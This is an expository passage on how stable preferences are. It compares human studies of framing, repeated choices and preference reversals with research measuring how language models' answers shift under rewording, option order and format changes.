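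Even the famous situation experiments look less overwhelming by this measure. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of personality research argued that traits such as honesty or sociability correlate too weakly with behaviour to explain much. Funder and Ozer responded in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983) by converting several classic results, including those of Milgram and of Darley and Batson, into correlations. These were about as large as the trait correlations that the critics had dismissed as small. In *One Hundred Years of Social Psychology Quantitatively Described* (2003), Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota compiled hundreds of meta-analyses and found that the typical effect in the field was weaker than those of the famous experiments.

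These correlations depend on the conditions the researchers choose. Darley and Batson could have raised theirs by making the late students even later, or lowered it by making them only slightly late. A trait's correlation likewise depends on how much the people in the sample differ, and on whether the researchers measure one act or average over many. A strong situation can also leave personality differences intact. If hurry makes everyone less likely to stop, the most helpful students may still stop most often.

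## The same person asked twice

A framing gap of 22 points, the average for problems like the outbreak, could mean that 22% of people would change their answer in the predicted direction if they saw both wordings, or that 59% would while others changed in the opposite direction. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people twice. When they do, people also change their answers to questions that have stayed the same.

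### Repeating an identical choice

Economists often repeat a question within an experiment to check the quality of the answers. Aydogan and Gao (2020) did so with 89 students in Rotterdam in *Experience and rationality under risk*. In a typical question, students chose between two bets. One offered a 33% chance of €24, and otherwise €17. The other offered a 33% chance of a larger prize, and otherwise €9. After each answer, the computer raised or lowered the larger prize to approach the amount at which the student would find the two bets equally good, which averaged about €60. By the seventh and last round, the two bets were almost equally attractive to that student. The computer later repeated one of these final choices, and 70.8% of the students chose the same bet again.

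Of the 26 students who switched, 11 gave answers that implied a higher value than before and 15 a lower one, a split that chance easily produces. A framing effect, by contrast, moves people disproportionately in one direction. Aydogan and Gao call their result satisfactory and note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in the literature.

Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018), in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, used a similar procedure. They asked 65 students to imagine having 50 more years to live and to choose between drugs that might lengthen or shorten that time. The researchers repeated choices from the third round, when the options were less finely balanced, and 76% of the answers stayed the same. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, had 146 students and recent graduates decide how two groups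 of people should share years of life and the risk of losing them. Everyone saw the same options, and 80.5% of the repeated choices matched. Across the three experiments, answers were more consistent the less closely the options were adjusted to each person's point of indifference. This is the order one would expect, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

Consistency in the social-risk study also depended on the topic. When asked whether both groups should have an equal chance of the longer life, 88% of people repeated their answer, compared with 75% when asked whether a group should face an extra risk in good circumstances or in bad ones. Much of this difference arises because people agreed with each other more about equal chances, where about 82% of all answers favoured equality, than about extra risk, where 56% of answers went one way. If everyone had answered at random with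 these probabilities, 70% of repeated answers would still have matched on equal chances and 51% on extra risk. These comparisons are rough, since the 82% and 56% each average three questions, of which the researchers repeated only one. A high repeat rate can therefore result from broad agreement on a question as well as from stable individual preferences.

### Preference plus noise

Economists usually explain such reversals by treating each choice as a preference plus noise. Suppose a person values option A at U(A) and option B at U(B). In a common version of the model, the probability of choosing A is

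P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/σ)),

where σ is the amount of noise. If the noise is independent each time, the chance that two choices disagree is 2 · P(A) · (1 − P(A)). It depends only on how far apart the two values are compared with σ.

| Difference in value, in units of σ | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
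| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

People reverse their choices more often when they are nearly indifferent between the options, because even a little noise can change which one they pick. The same noise rarely matters when the options differ more in value. Reversal rates from near-indifferent choices therefore overstate how often people would change their minds about options they clearly rank. In Rotterdam, 29% of students switched, which corresponds to an 82% chance of choosing the preferred bet each time if that chance was the same for every student.

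The same formula turns a language model's scores for two tokens into probabilities, with temperature in place of σ. An experimenter can set a model's temperature but has to infer a person's σ from inconsistent choices. Even then, the experimenter can learn only how large σ is relative to the values, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged.

Other versions of the model add a small fixed chance of a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, however good or bad the options are. Still others assume that the person's taste for risk varies from moment to moment and that each choice follows the taste of that moment. Repeating a single choice isn't enough to distinguish these versions. Their predictions differ most when one option is better whatever the person's taste for risk. All 86 of Tversky and Kahneman's participants took the combined gamble that was $10 better whether they won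 or lost. The formula above would predict some mistakes, because $10 is small compared with the hundreds of dollars at stake. The result therefore fits varying tastes better than noise of a fixed size.

If each choice reflects a stable preference plus noise, a measurement based on several choices should be steadier than any one of them. In the drug experiment, Attema and colleagues repeated the whole search of about five choices for one tipping point. People's new values were close to their old ones, with a correlation of 0.92 when they knew the odds and 0.93 when they knew only a range. These correlations somewhat exaggerate the stability, because the procedure built each tipping point on the person's previous one, and those earlier points already differed widely between people. Still, the differences between old and new values centred on zero, as expected if people wavered around a fairly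 stable point.

Such stability may not carry over from one gamble to another. Wong and Cheng (2013), in *Predictable or Not?*, asked 105 people in Hong Kong to choose between a sure HK$240 and a 25% chance of HK$1,000. They also asked them to choose between a sure HK$30 and an 80% chance of HK$45, with the outbreak problem in between. The first choice explained 0% of the variance in the other. By the researchers' counts, 56 people (53%) took the sure option both times or gambled both times, and completely unrelated answers would have given 52%. Among 96 other people who faced losses, one choice explained 7% of the variance in the other, and 65% made matching choices where unrelated answers would have given 56%. (The article itself gives 55% and 60% for matching choices, but these figures don't agree with its counts.)

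These gambles were similar but not identical, so a person with a steady attitude to risk could reasonably take one and refuse the other. If the HK$45 gamble is more tempting, anyone who accepts the HK$1,000 gamble should accept both, but 19 of the 36 who accepted it refused the HK$45 one. If the HK$1,000 gamble is more tempting, anyone who refuses it should refuse both, but 30 of the 69 who refused it accepted the HK$45 one. So a single scale of boldness, with no randomness in people's answers, can't explain the results. People may instead have separate attitudes to long shots and near certainties.

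An R² of zero also doesn't show that individuals are erratic. Wong and Cheng compare their participants with fruit flies in a tube with a light at one end. Only some of the flies ran to the light, and those that ran once were no more likely than the rest to run the next time. This would happen if every fly had the same probability of running, even if that probability never changed. Wong and Cheng suggest that this unpredictability leaves room for free will, but acknowledge that randomness would look the same.

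### Both wordings for one person

To test framing within one person, researchers have to prevent the first answer from influencing the next. In *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago describe a long-standing assumption that people who discover the purpose of the test will override their initial answer and choose coherently. Researchers therefore usually put other questions or a delay between the two wordings. People who see both wordings still show framing effects, though these are often smaller than the effects between separate groups.

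A smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that people's preferences are steadier than the group experiments suggest. Mandel and Kapler describe an experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir in which people who enjoy effortful thinking were as susceptible to the wording as anyone else when they saw one version, but more consistent when they saw both. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that these people were better at noticing that the two problems were the same. If so, their consistency would come partly from matching an answer they remembered. Another experiment cited by Mandel and Kapler left a week between the wordings and found no link between consistency and enjoyment of thinking. Forgetting could explain that result, but so could a link that was weak or absent to begin with.

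These studies give no agreed figure for the share of people who reverse, partly because they count different things. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* notes that researchers have defined susceptibility in several ways. Some researchers compare a person's answers to two wordings. Others, including Mandel and Kapler, count a single answer as susceptible if it fits the predicted pattern, which also includes some people who would choose the same option under either wording.

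If nobody flipped opposite to the predicted direction, a 22-point gap would mean that 78% of people answered consistently. If noise made 10% flip the opposite way, 32% would have to flip as predicted, and 58% would answer consistently. The lower figure seems more realistic given how often people change their answer when asked the same question twice, but it is only a guess until someone reports all the counts for the same problem.

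Asking a person many questions instead of two makes it possible to estimate their probability of gambling under each wording, as one does for a model. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* reports an experiment in which 43 students made 480 choices each, and another in which 262 people made 80 each online. The researchers varied the wording, the number of people at risk, the odds, the disease and the time limit. The effect of wording on how often people gambled depended on their general style of taking risks. However, someone who answers 480 similar questions may settle into a routine that they would not use for a single important decision.

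Druckman, in *Evaluating framing effects*, proposes a different comparison, in which some people read the survival wording, some the mortality wording and some both. He argues that the combined version provides a baseline for judging how far each wording moves people from their unadulterated preferences. This baseline is useful because a gap between the two single-wording groups doesn't show which wording shifted answers more. But if people construct their preferences from what they read, the combined version is just another description, and answers to it are no better evidence of what they really wanted.

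### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences can reverse even when the description of the options stays the same. They changed only the form of the answer, asking people either to choose between two bets or to put a price on each. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, used pairs such as this:

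| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 29 in 30 | €8 | €7.73 |
| Long shot | 10 in 30 | €24 | €8.00 |

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but then says the safe bet is worth €7 in cash and the long shot €9. Taken literally, these prices mean that they would rather have the long shot than €8, and €8 than the safe bet. They should therefore prefer the long shot to the safe bet, which contradicts their choice. This is the classic preference reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, is less common.

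The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such results came from careless answers or a lack of real incentives. They tested these and other explanations in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and the reversals persisted when people played for real money.

López-Pérez and Spiegelman ruled out another possible explanation, that people state a price strategically, as they might in a negotiation. At the end of their experiment, the computer picked one pair of bets and either the participant's choice or their prices for that pair. If it picked the prices, the participant played the bet they had priced higher. Only which price was higher mattered, so pricing was effectively another way to choose a bet.

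Their 325 participants in Madrid and Montpellier each faced three pairs, and made the classic reversal on 17.1% of pairs and the opposite one on 7.0%. If errors were equally likely in both directions, noise would account for about 7 points of the 17, leaving about 10 points for the change from choosing to pricing. Two thirds of the participants never made the classic reversal. Fourteen people, or about 4%, made it on all three pairs and accounted for a quarter of all classic reversals. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on each pair, we would expect only one or two people to reverse on all three. Some people therefore seem much more prone to it than others, although neither a test of reflective thinking nor speed at mental arithmetic predicted who they were.

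The classic reversal may occur because people find a chance of winning hard to judge without another bet for comparison, so they give a large prize too much weight when they price bets separately. López-Pérez and Spiegelman had one group keep a written record of the bets and their answers, which should have made comparison easier. The classic reversal was more common with the record (19.4% of pairs) than without it (13.9%), so forgetting the other bet is unlikely to be the main cause. Another explanation is that people asked for a price in euros start from the prize in euros and adjust too little for the odds, which a written record would not prevent.

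### Stability over months and years

Economists have traditionally assumed that people's tastes stay fixed, and that their choices change because prices, incomes and circumstances change. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* traces this assumption to Stigler and Becker, and cites a review in which Chuang and Schechter found risk attitudes moderately stable over time.

How stable people's preferences look depends heavily on the measure. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, others asked how often they did risky things such as drinking or gambling, and others had them choose between lotteries or perform similar tasks. Estimated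 reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency and 0.25 for choice tasks. Within the frequency measures, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters.

Stated willingness to take risks was somewhat less stable than the major personality traits. Choice tasks were less reliable even than measures of people's current feelings. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between two sessions, usually one or two weeks apart, as evidence that a measure is reliable.

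Bagaïni and colleagues also found correlations of only around 0.1 or less between different types of measure, so people who call themselves risk-takers are barely more likely to gamble in a laboratory task. Low reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so it is doubtful that they all capture a single underlying risk preference with different amounts of noise.

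A retest correlation depends on how much people differ from one another as well as how often they change their answers, so a low correlation does not mean that people often change their answers. Suppose that 12% of people switch between two sessions, with equal numbers switching each way. The correlation is 0.76 if half the group takes the sure option each time, but only 0.33 if 90% do. The 0.25 for choice tasks therefore can't be converted into a reversal rate.

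Personal values, such as how much weight someone gives to security or to the welfare of others, seem to be more stable than choices in laboratory tasks. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed a large sample of New Zealand adults over three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Part of the extra stability may come from the method, because values questionnaires ask for general self-descriptions and combine several answers. In that respect they are more like the stated-willingness questions than like a single choice.

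### A fair human baseline

A fair baseline for language models would separate the effect of rewording from the inconsistency that people show anyway. For this, each person would have to answer each wording at least twice, without remembering the earlier answers. Suppose someone takes the sure option with probability p under gain wording and q under loss wording. An answer to one wording will differ from an answer to the other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording will differ, averaged over the two wordings, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other gives

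extra reversals due to wording = (p − q)².

Averaged over many people, the reversals added by rewording would show whether everyone shifted partway or some people switched completely, which the group gap alone doesn't show. If a 22-point gap arises because everyone's probability shifts by 22 points, rewording adds only about 5 percentage points to the reversal rate (0.22² = 0.048). If it arises because 22% of people switch completely and the rest don't move, rewording adds 22 points. For GPT-4.1, taking its averages of 100% and 38% at face value, rewording adds 38 points (0.62² = 0.38).

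None of the human experiments described here provides everything this calculation needs. The repeat rates come from gambles and health choices, many of them between options that participants valued almost equally, rather than from the outbreak problem. The framing experiments would need to repeat each of the two wordings unchanged and test several paraphrases of each, since the gap between a model's answers to the two wordings can vary widely between paraphrases. Most participants in the repeat-choice experiments were students, who may be more or less consistent than other people.

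Unlike a model in a new conversation, a person who repeats a choice after ten minutes may remember the earlier answer. Waiting several weeks would reduce this problem, but the person's mood, finances or experience may change in that time, and some reversals would then reflect those changes instead of noise.

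## Changing the wording, order and format of questions put to language models

Researchers can ask a language model both versions of a question repeatedly in separate conversations, so that earlier answers do not affect later ones, as they can in experiments on people. They can also change irrelevant details, such as the letters that label the options. Rewording is harder to assess, because two texts that seem to describe the same options may give different information.

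### Option letters, positions and the habit of saying no

Format sensitivity first drew attention in tests with right answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning. Changes as small as an added space or different punctuation could affect the score. The 76-point difference was a worst case among older models, and it concerns accuracy. A model can fail a task because it mishandles the layout, without any change in its preferences.

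In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing only the labels of the options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier studies of models' moral views had partly measured how the options were presented.

A simple check for such habits is to swap the order of the two options. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged which of two answers to a question was better, and the researchers counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The table shows the results for some of OpenAI's models, from older to newer.

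| Model | Verdict changed, first test set | Verdict changed, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Random variation doesn't explain the older models' results. When the researchers repeated the same request to GPT-4.1 mini, it never changed its verdict in 96 attempts. The older models also made more mistakes on the second test set, where they changed their verdicts more often, so position seems to matter most when a model can't tell which answer is better. Newer models may be steadier mainly because they find the right answer more often. Questions about preferences have no right answer, so the improvement may not fully carry over to them.

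Some models also favour one answer to yes-or-no questions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers asked 16 models whether an action would be wise, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it would be unwise or a mistake. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly said no either way. They said yes 15% to 20% of the time when asked whether the action was wise and, with one exception, 9% to 26% of the time when the question was reversed. The first wording alone would suggest that these models are reluctant to act, while the reversed wordings would suggest that they favour acting about 75% to 90% of the time.

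*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tested judgments about stories in several languages and found an average lean towards "no" of 0.11. That figure is half the difference between results from two opposite wordings, so the two wordings gave results about 22 points apart. The lean varied with the combination of model and language, and putting the question in the negative reversed its direction in 19 of 48 cases. Researchers therefore can't measure the lean once and subtract it from every later result. A lean towards the second of two options was smaller, at 0.05, and depended more on the model than on the language.

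People show something similar. In the 1941 survey, more Americans declined to allow speeches against democracy than wanted to forbid them. Part of such a gap can be reasonable, since someone may be unwilling either to endorse a thing or to ban it, and an action may be neither wise nor unwise. But the answers of the four models that said no to nearly everything differed by more than 50 points between most pairs of opposite wordings, and it is hard to believe that so many of the actions fell in between.

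### Personality questionnaires in 250 different orders

Tosato and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of question order, called PERSIST, with 25 open models and more than 2 million responses. Each model rated 71 statements, such as "Tends to be lazy", from two standard personality questionnaires on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The models rated the statements in 250 random orders. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for this test, so the variation came almost entirely from the order. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had standard deviations above 0.3 points.

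A model that answered 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% would have a standard deviation of 0.3, since √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Its ratings would differ between two randomly chosen orders 18% of the time, and only by one step. Tosato and colleagues warn that responses two or three standard deviations from the average could amount to sudden shifts in behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.3, such responses would be 0.6 to 0.9 points from the average, which is less than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Ratings of individual statements may have varied much more than the average.

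Order mattered in this experiment only because the earlier statements and ratings stayed in the conversation, so changing the order changed the context of each question and not only its format. People respond to such changes too, as they did in Many Labs when the order of the questions about foreign reporters changed. A person who has just called themselves hard-working may also rate the next statement differently.

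The researchers also tested 100 paraphrases of each statement. Paraphrasing made the ratings vary more than reordering alone in the four largest models in this comparison, but made no reliable difference in 19 smaller models. The researchers also wrote new versions of the questionnaires to suit language models, replacing "Is depressed, blue", for example, with "Focuses on negative aspects". Ratings varied about as much as before, so the instability doesn't come only from asking a language model about human moods.

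These are self-descriptions, and a model whose rating for "Is talkative" varies between 4 and 5 might still choose consistently between two options. Tosato and colleagues conclude that models lack the relatively stable self-image that people have. But they didn't give any person the questionnaire in 250 different orders, so the study doesn't show how much more a model's ratings vary than a person's.

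### Two versions of a vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect of wording in these studies. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models a puzzle in which everyone votes for option A or option B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others also choose it. Each model answered two differently worded versions of the puzzle, 20 times each. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second.

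Both percentages count refusals and unclear replies as not choosing B. Without those replies, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%, a gap of 72 points. Anthropic's Claude models never chose B under the first text and never chose A under the second, though at least a quarter of their replies to each text were refusals or unclear. Mistral's models went from no B answers to only B answers. The three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

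The two texts state different facts, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. The payoffs are the same if the reader fills in what each text leaves out, except in an exact tie, which the second text doesn't cover.

| Fact | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who chooses A survives | Stated | Left to inference |
| If most people choose B, everyone survives | Left to inference | Stated |
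| People who choose B die if too few others do | Stated | Stated |
| Every living human must choose | Stated | Not stated |

The first text highlights the safety of A, and the second highlights the benefit of B. The 64.5-point gap is therefore closer to the 51-point gap that DeKay produced in people by leaving out selected facts than to the usual gap for the standard outbreak problem.

Even with complete information, people could reasonably answer the two texts differently, because whether B is a good choice depends on what others will do. Someone who reads that a majority for B saves everyone may expect other readers of the same text to choose B, and so feel safer choosing it too. Someone who reads first that A guarantees survival may expect nearly everyone to choose A. The wording can therefore change what people expect of others without changing their priorities. This doesn't apply to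 the outbreak problem, where nobody else's choice affects the outcome.

The design also makes the gap look more certain than it is. At the low temperature of 0.1, a moderate change in a model's probabilities can turn nearly all A answers into nearly all B answers. The 20 runs of each model are nearly identical, but the significance tests count them as separate observations and so overstate the evidence. The study compares only one pair of texts, and Chandramouli and Gernand's results suggest that other paraphrases could give a quite different gap.

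Rewording had little effect in a study that screened its paraphrases more strictly. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), models had to decide, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour under an awning first, leaving the other in the rain for another minute. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, which left 262. Across four models, they found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the subject to be protected, here the dog, first. The result is an average, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

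### General principles and particular cases

A model may endorse a principle in general and then choose against it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete situations for each. They asked each general question in ten wordings, then compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often its choices in the situations followed it. On average, the two figures differed by 37 points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues excluded a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

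Much of this difference is not inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one person to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not when swerving would kill two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, but someone can consistently accept one death to save five and reject two. Another general question asked whether models should avoid gender stereotypes. The matching task was to complete a sentence about a nurse using "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

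The model often had to answer the general questions with "yes" or "no", and the situations with "A" or "B". A tendency to say no, or to choose the first option, would add to the measured difference even if the model followed the same principle in both.

The clearest inconsistency appeared when GPT-4.1 chose a date while playing a character. As Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over an average-looking one with a higher income. As Kate, offered men with the same looks and incomes, it chose the man with the higher income. When asked why, it said that he was more compatible with her and didn't mention gender. Only the names and sexes had changed, so gender evidently influenced the choice. However, because the model was playing a character, the test may show what it predicts about men and women rather than what it would choose as the default assistant.

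### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for stability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The models had to say which state of the world they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1.0 and repeated it with the options swapped.

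The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test in full. An algorithm therefore started with a random selection and then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers used the answers to fit a utility for each outcome, on the assumption that its value varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

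P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time. This is the preference-plus-noise model that economists use for people, with a separate amount of noise for each option.

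The fitting procedure will produce scores for any set of choices, even random ones. The researchers therefore checked whether the scores predicted choices left out of the fitting. These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers to the three questions would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

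In some close comparisons, the order of the options strongly affected the choice. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled A. It chose the money in either position when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B when it had no firm preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter. When the researchers averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, the utilities predicted other choices better.

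A simpler explanation for the same answers is that the model's scores include a small constant bonus for the letter A. The bonus would decide the choice when the two outcomes are close in value, but not when one is much better. The model would then answer A in both orders for $3,000 but not for $1,000 or $10,000, even if it had not learned a way to express indifference. Averaging over the two orders helps under either explanation. Researchers who used only one order could have concluded that GPT-4o prefers $3,000 to a car, or the reverse, depending on which came first.

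To test whether the utilities were robust, Mazeika and colleagues measured them again for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using altered prompts. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed capital letters and spacing, and replaced A and B with labels such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long stretches of software code. They report that the utilities from these versions correlated highly with each other, and far more than with randomly generated scores. The smaller format changes therefore did not greatly change the models' overall rankings, though the early results on accuracy might suggest they would.

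The "framing" test changed the wording of the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" It did not change the wording of the outcomes, so it is not a test of framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. The comparisons also used only each outcome's average utility, so they would not detect a change that made the model less decisive without altering its ranking.

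### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation near 1 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it allows a fair number of choices to change. Suppose the utilities under two wordings are jointly normal with correlation r, and pick two options at random. The difference between their utilities under one wording then also has correlation r with the difference under the other. The preference flips when the two differences have opposite signs, and

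probability of a flip = arccos(r) / π.

The formula comes from a geometric argument. After rescaling, the second difference equals r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal variable. The first difference and the independent variable are the coordinates of a random point on a plane, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The two differences have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges cover 2·arccos(r) of the full circle's 2π.

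The table also gives the flip rate for pairs whose utilities differ by a fixed amount under the first wording. This amount is measured in standard deviations of the utility difference between two random options.

| Correlation | Random pair | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 24% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 38% | 6% | 0.1% |
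| 0.80 | 20% | 45% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 48% | 39% | 28% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the two wordings produce opposite preferences for one random pair in ten. As with people's reversals, most of these involve options that are close in value, and clear preferences hardly ever flip. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a model reliably prefers curing a disease to receiving a kayak, but much weaker evidence that its choice between two similar tax policies would stay the same if the question were reworded.

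Not every flip would be due to the wording, because each utility is estimated from a limited number of answers. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 when they changed only the temperature. A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to flips in about 5% of random pairs, so sampling error may also account for some of the flips under a new wording. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two sets of answers express the same preferences. When the researchers used persona prompts to simulate politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98.

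The real flip rate may be higher than the formula gives, because the utilities may not be normally distributed. If a few outcomes have extreme utilities, as the asteroid impact presumably does, they can keep the correlation high even when many ordinary outcomes change rank. Counting the flipped pairs directly would avoid this problem.

### The ladder test

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) studies close comparisons. It takes statements from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and adds three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best. In one example, the quality of a generator ranges from poor to excellent. If a model prefers the original statement to some other outcome, it should also prefer an improved version to that outcome. If it prefers the other outcome to the improved version, but still prefers the improved version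 to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and human reviewers flagged 35 of the resulting ladders for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the steps was clear, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. This required about 420,000 answers from each model, all at temperature 0.

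Each ladder and fixed statement together give a curve of seven win rates, where a win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if its win rates never fall from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth rate were 48%, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen the fifth version less often than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and the table shows the share that passed.

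| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' preferences are. They also question whether coherence grows with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. They suggest that smaller models might become more coherent because they often learn from the outputs of larger ones.

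The test is strict because a single dip makes a curve fail. If each of the six upward steps had an independent 86% chance of holding, about 41% of curves would pass, which is GPT-5.4's score without reasoning. Its score with reasoning corresponds to about 91% per step. Models do better on more lenient measures. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better of two versions 99% of the time when it compared them directly. Across all 16 model configurations, 77% of curves had a statistically reliable upward trend.

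These results are compatible with the high correlations. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in value, and close comparisons are likely to flip even when two sets of utilities agree well overall. The evidence so far suggests that these models' broad rankings are fairly stable, while the finer ordering is much less so. The direct comparisons show that the models can tell which version is better, so most of the dips can't come from failing to notice the difference.

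A flat curve also passes, which makes the test too easy in one respect. If a model rejects all seven versions of a statement because the alternative is saving a child's life, its win rate is 0% for every version and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its curves had a reliable upward trend, the lowest share in the study. Its high score may therefore come partly from responding less to the differences between versions.

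The ladders may cause some of the failures. One check tested whether each step changed only the intended quality. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed and 22 failed, and the researchers kept the 115 inconclusive ones unless another check removed them. A model could therefore be reacting reasonably to something else the rewriting changed. The breakdown by topic is weaker evidence still, because religion had one ladder and personal freedom had three. Ajayi and colleagues report that models were least coherent on these two topics, and suggest that the training texts conflict more on them.

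The researchers did not give the test to people, so a score of 41% or 80% doesn't show whether models are less coherent than humans. They suggest that a coherent chooser should score close to 100%, but that would be hard for a person. Suppose someone's true chance of choosing a statement rises from 50% to 55% when the statement improves. With 20 independent answers to each version, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that they choose the better version less often than the worse one, and a full curve has six such steps. Sampling noise is less likely to explain the models' inconsistencies, because at temperature 0 they mostly repeat their answers, and the researchers report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%.

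### Whether reasoning makes answers steadier

Reasoning raised the ladder scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points. It made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning generally made personality ratings vary more. They ran that comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so the reasoning could differ between runs. Reasoning may help a model notice that one option is an improved version of another, but help less with a question such as whether it is talkative, which has no clear answer to work out.

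Wang and Zhang compared runs of the survival vote with and without visible reasoning. Without it, models chose option B in 5% of responses to the first text and 81% of responses to the second. With it, the figures were 0.3% and 25%, so the gap shrank from 76 points to 25. Reasoning may help a model infer from the second text that choosing A is always safe, which the first text states outright. But the two sets of runs used different mixes of models, which may explain some of the difference.

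## Changing the persona a language model adopts

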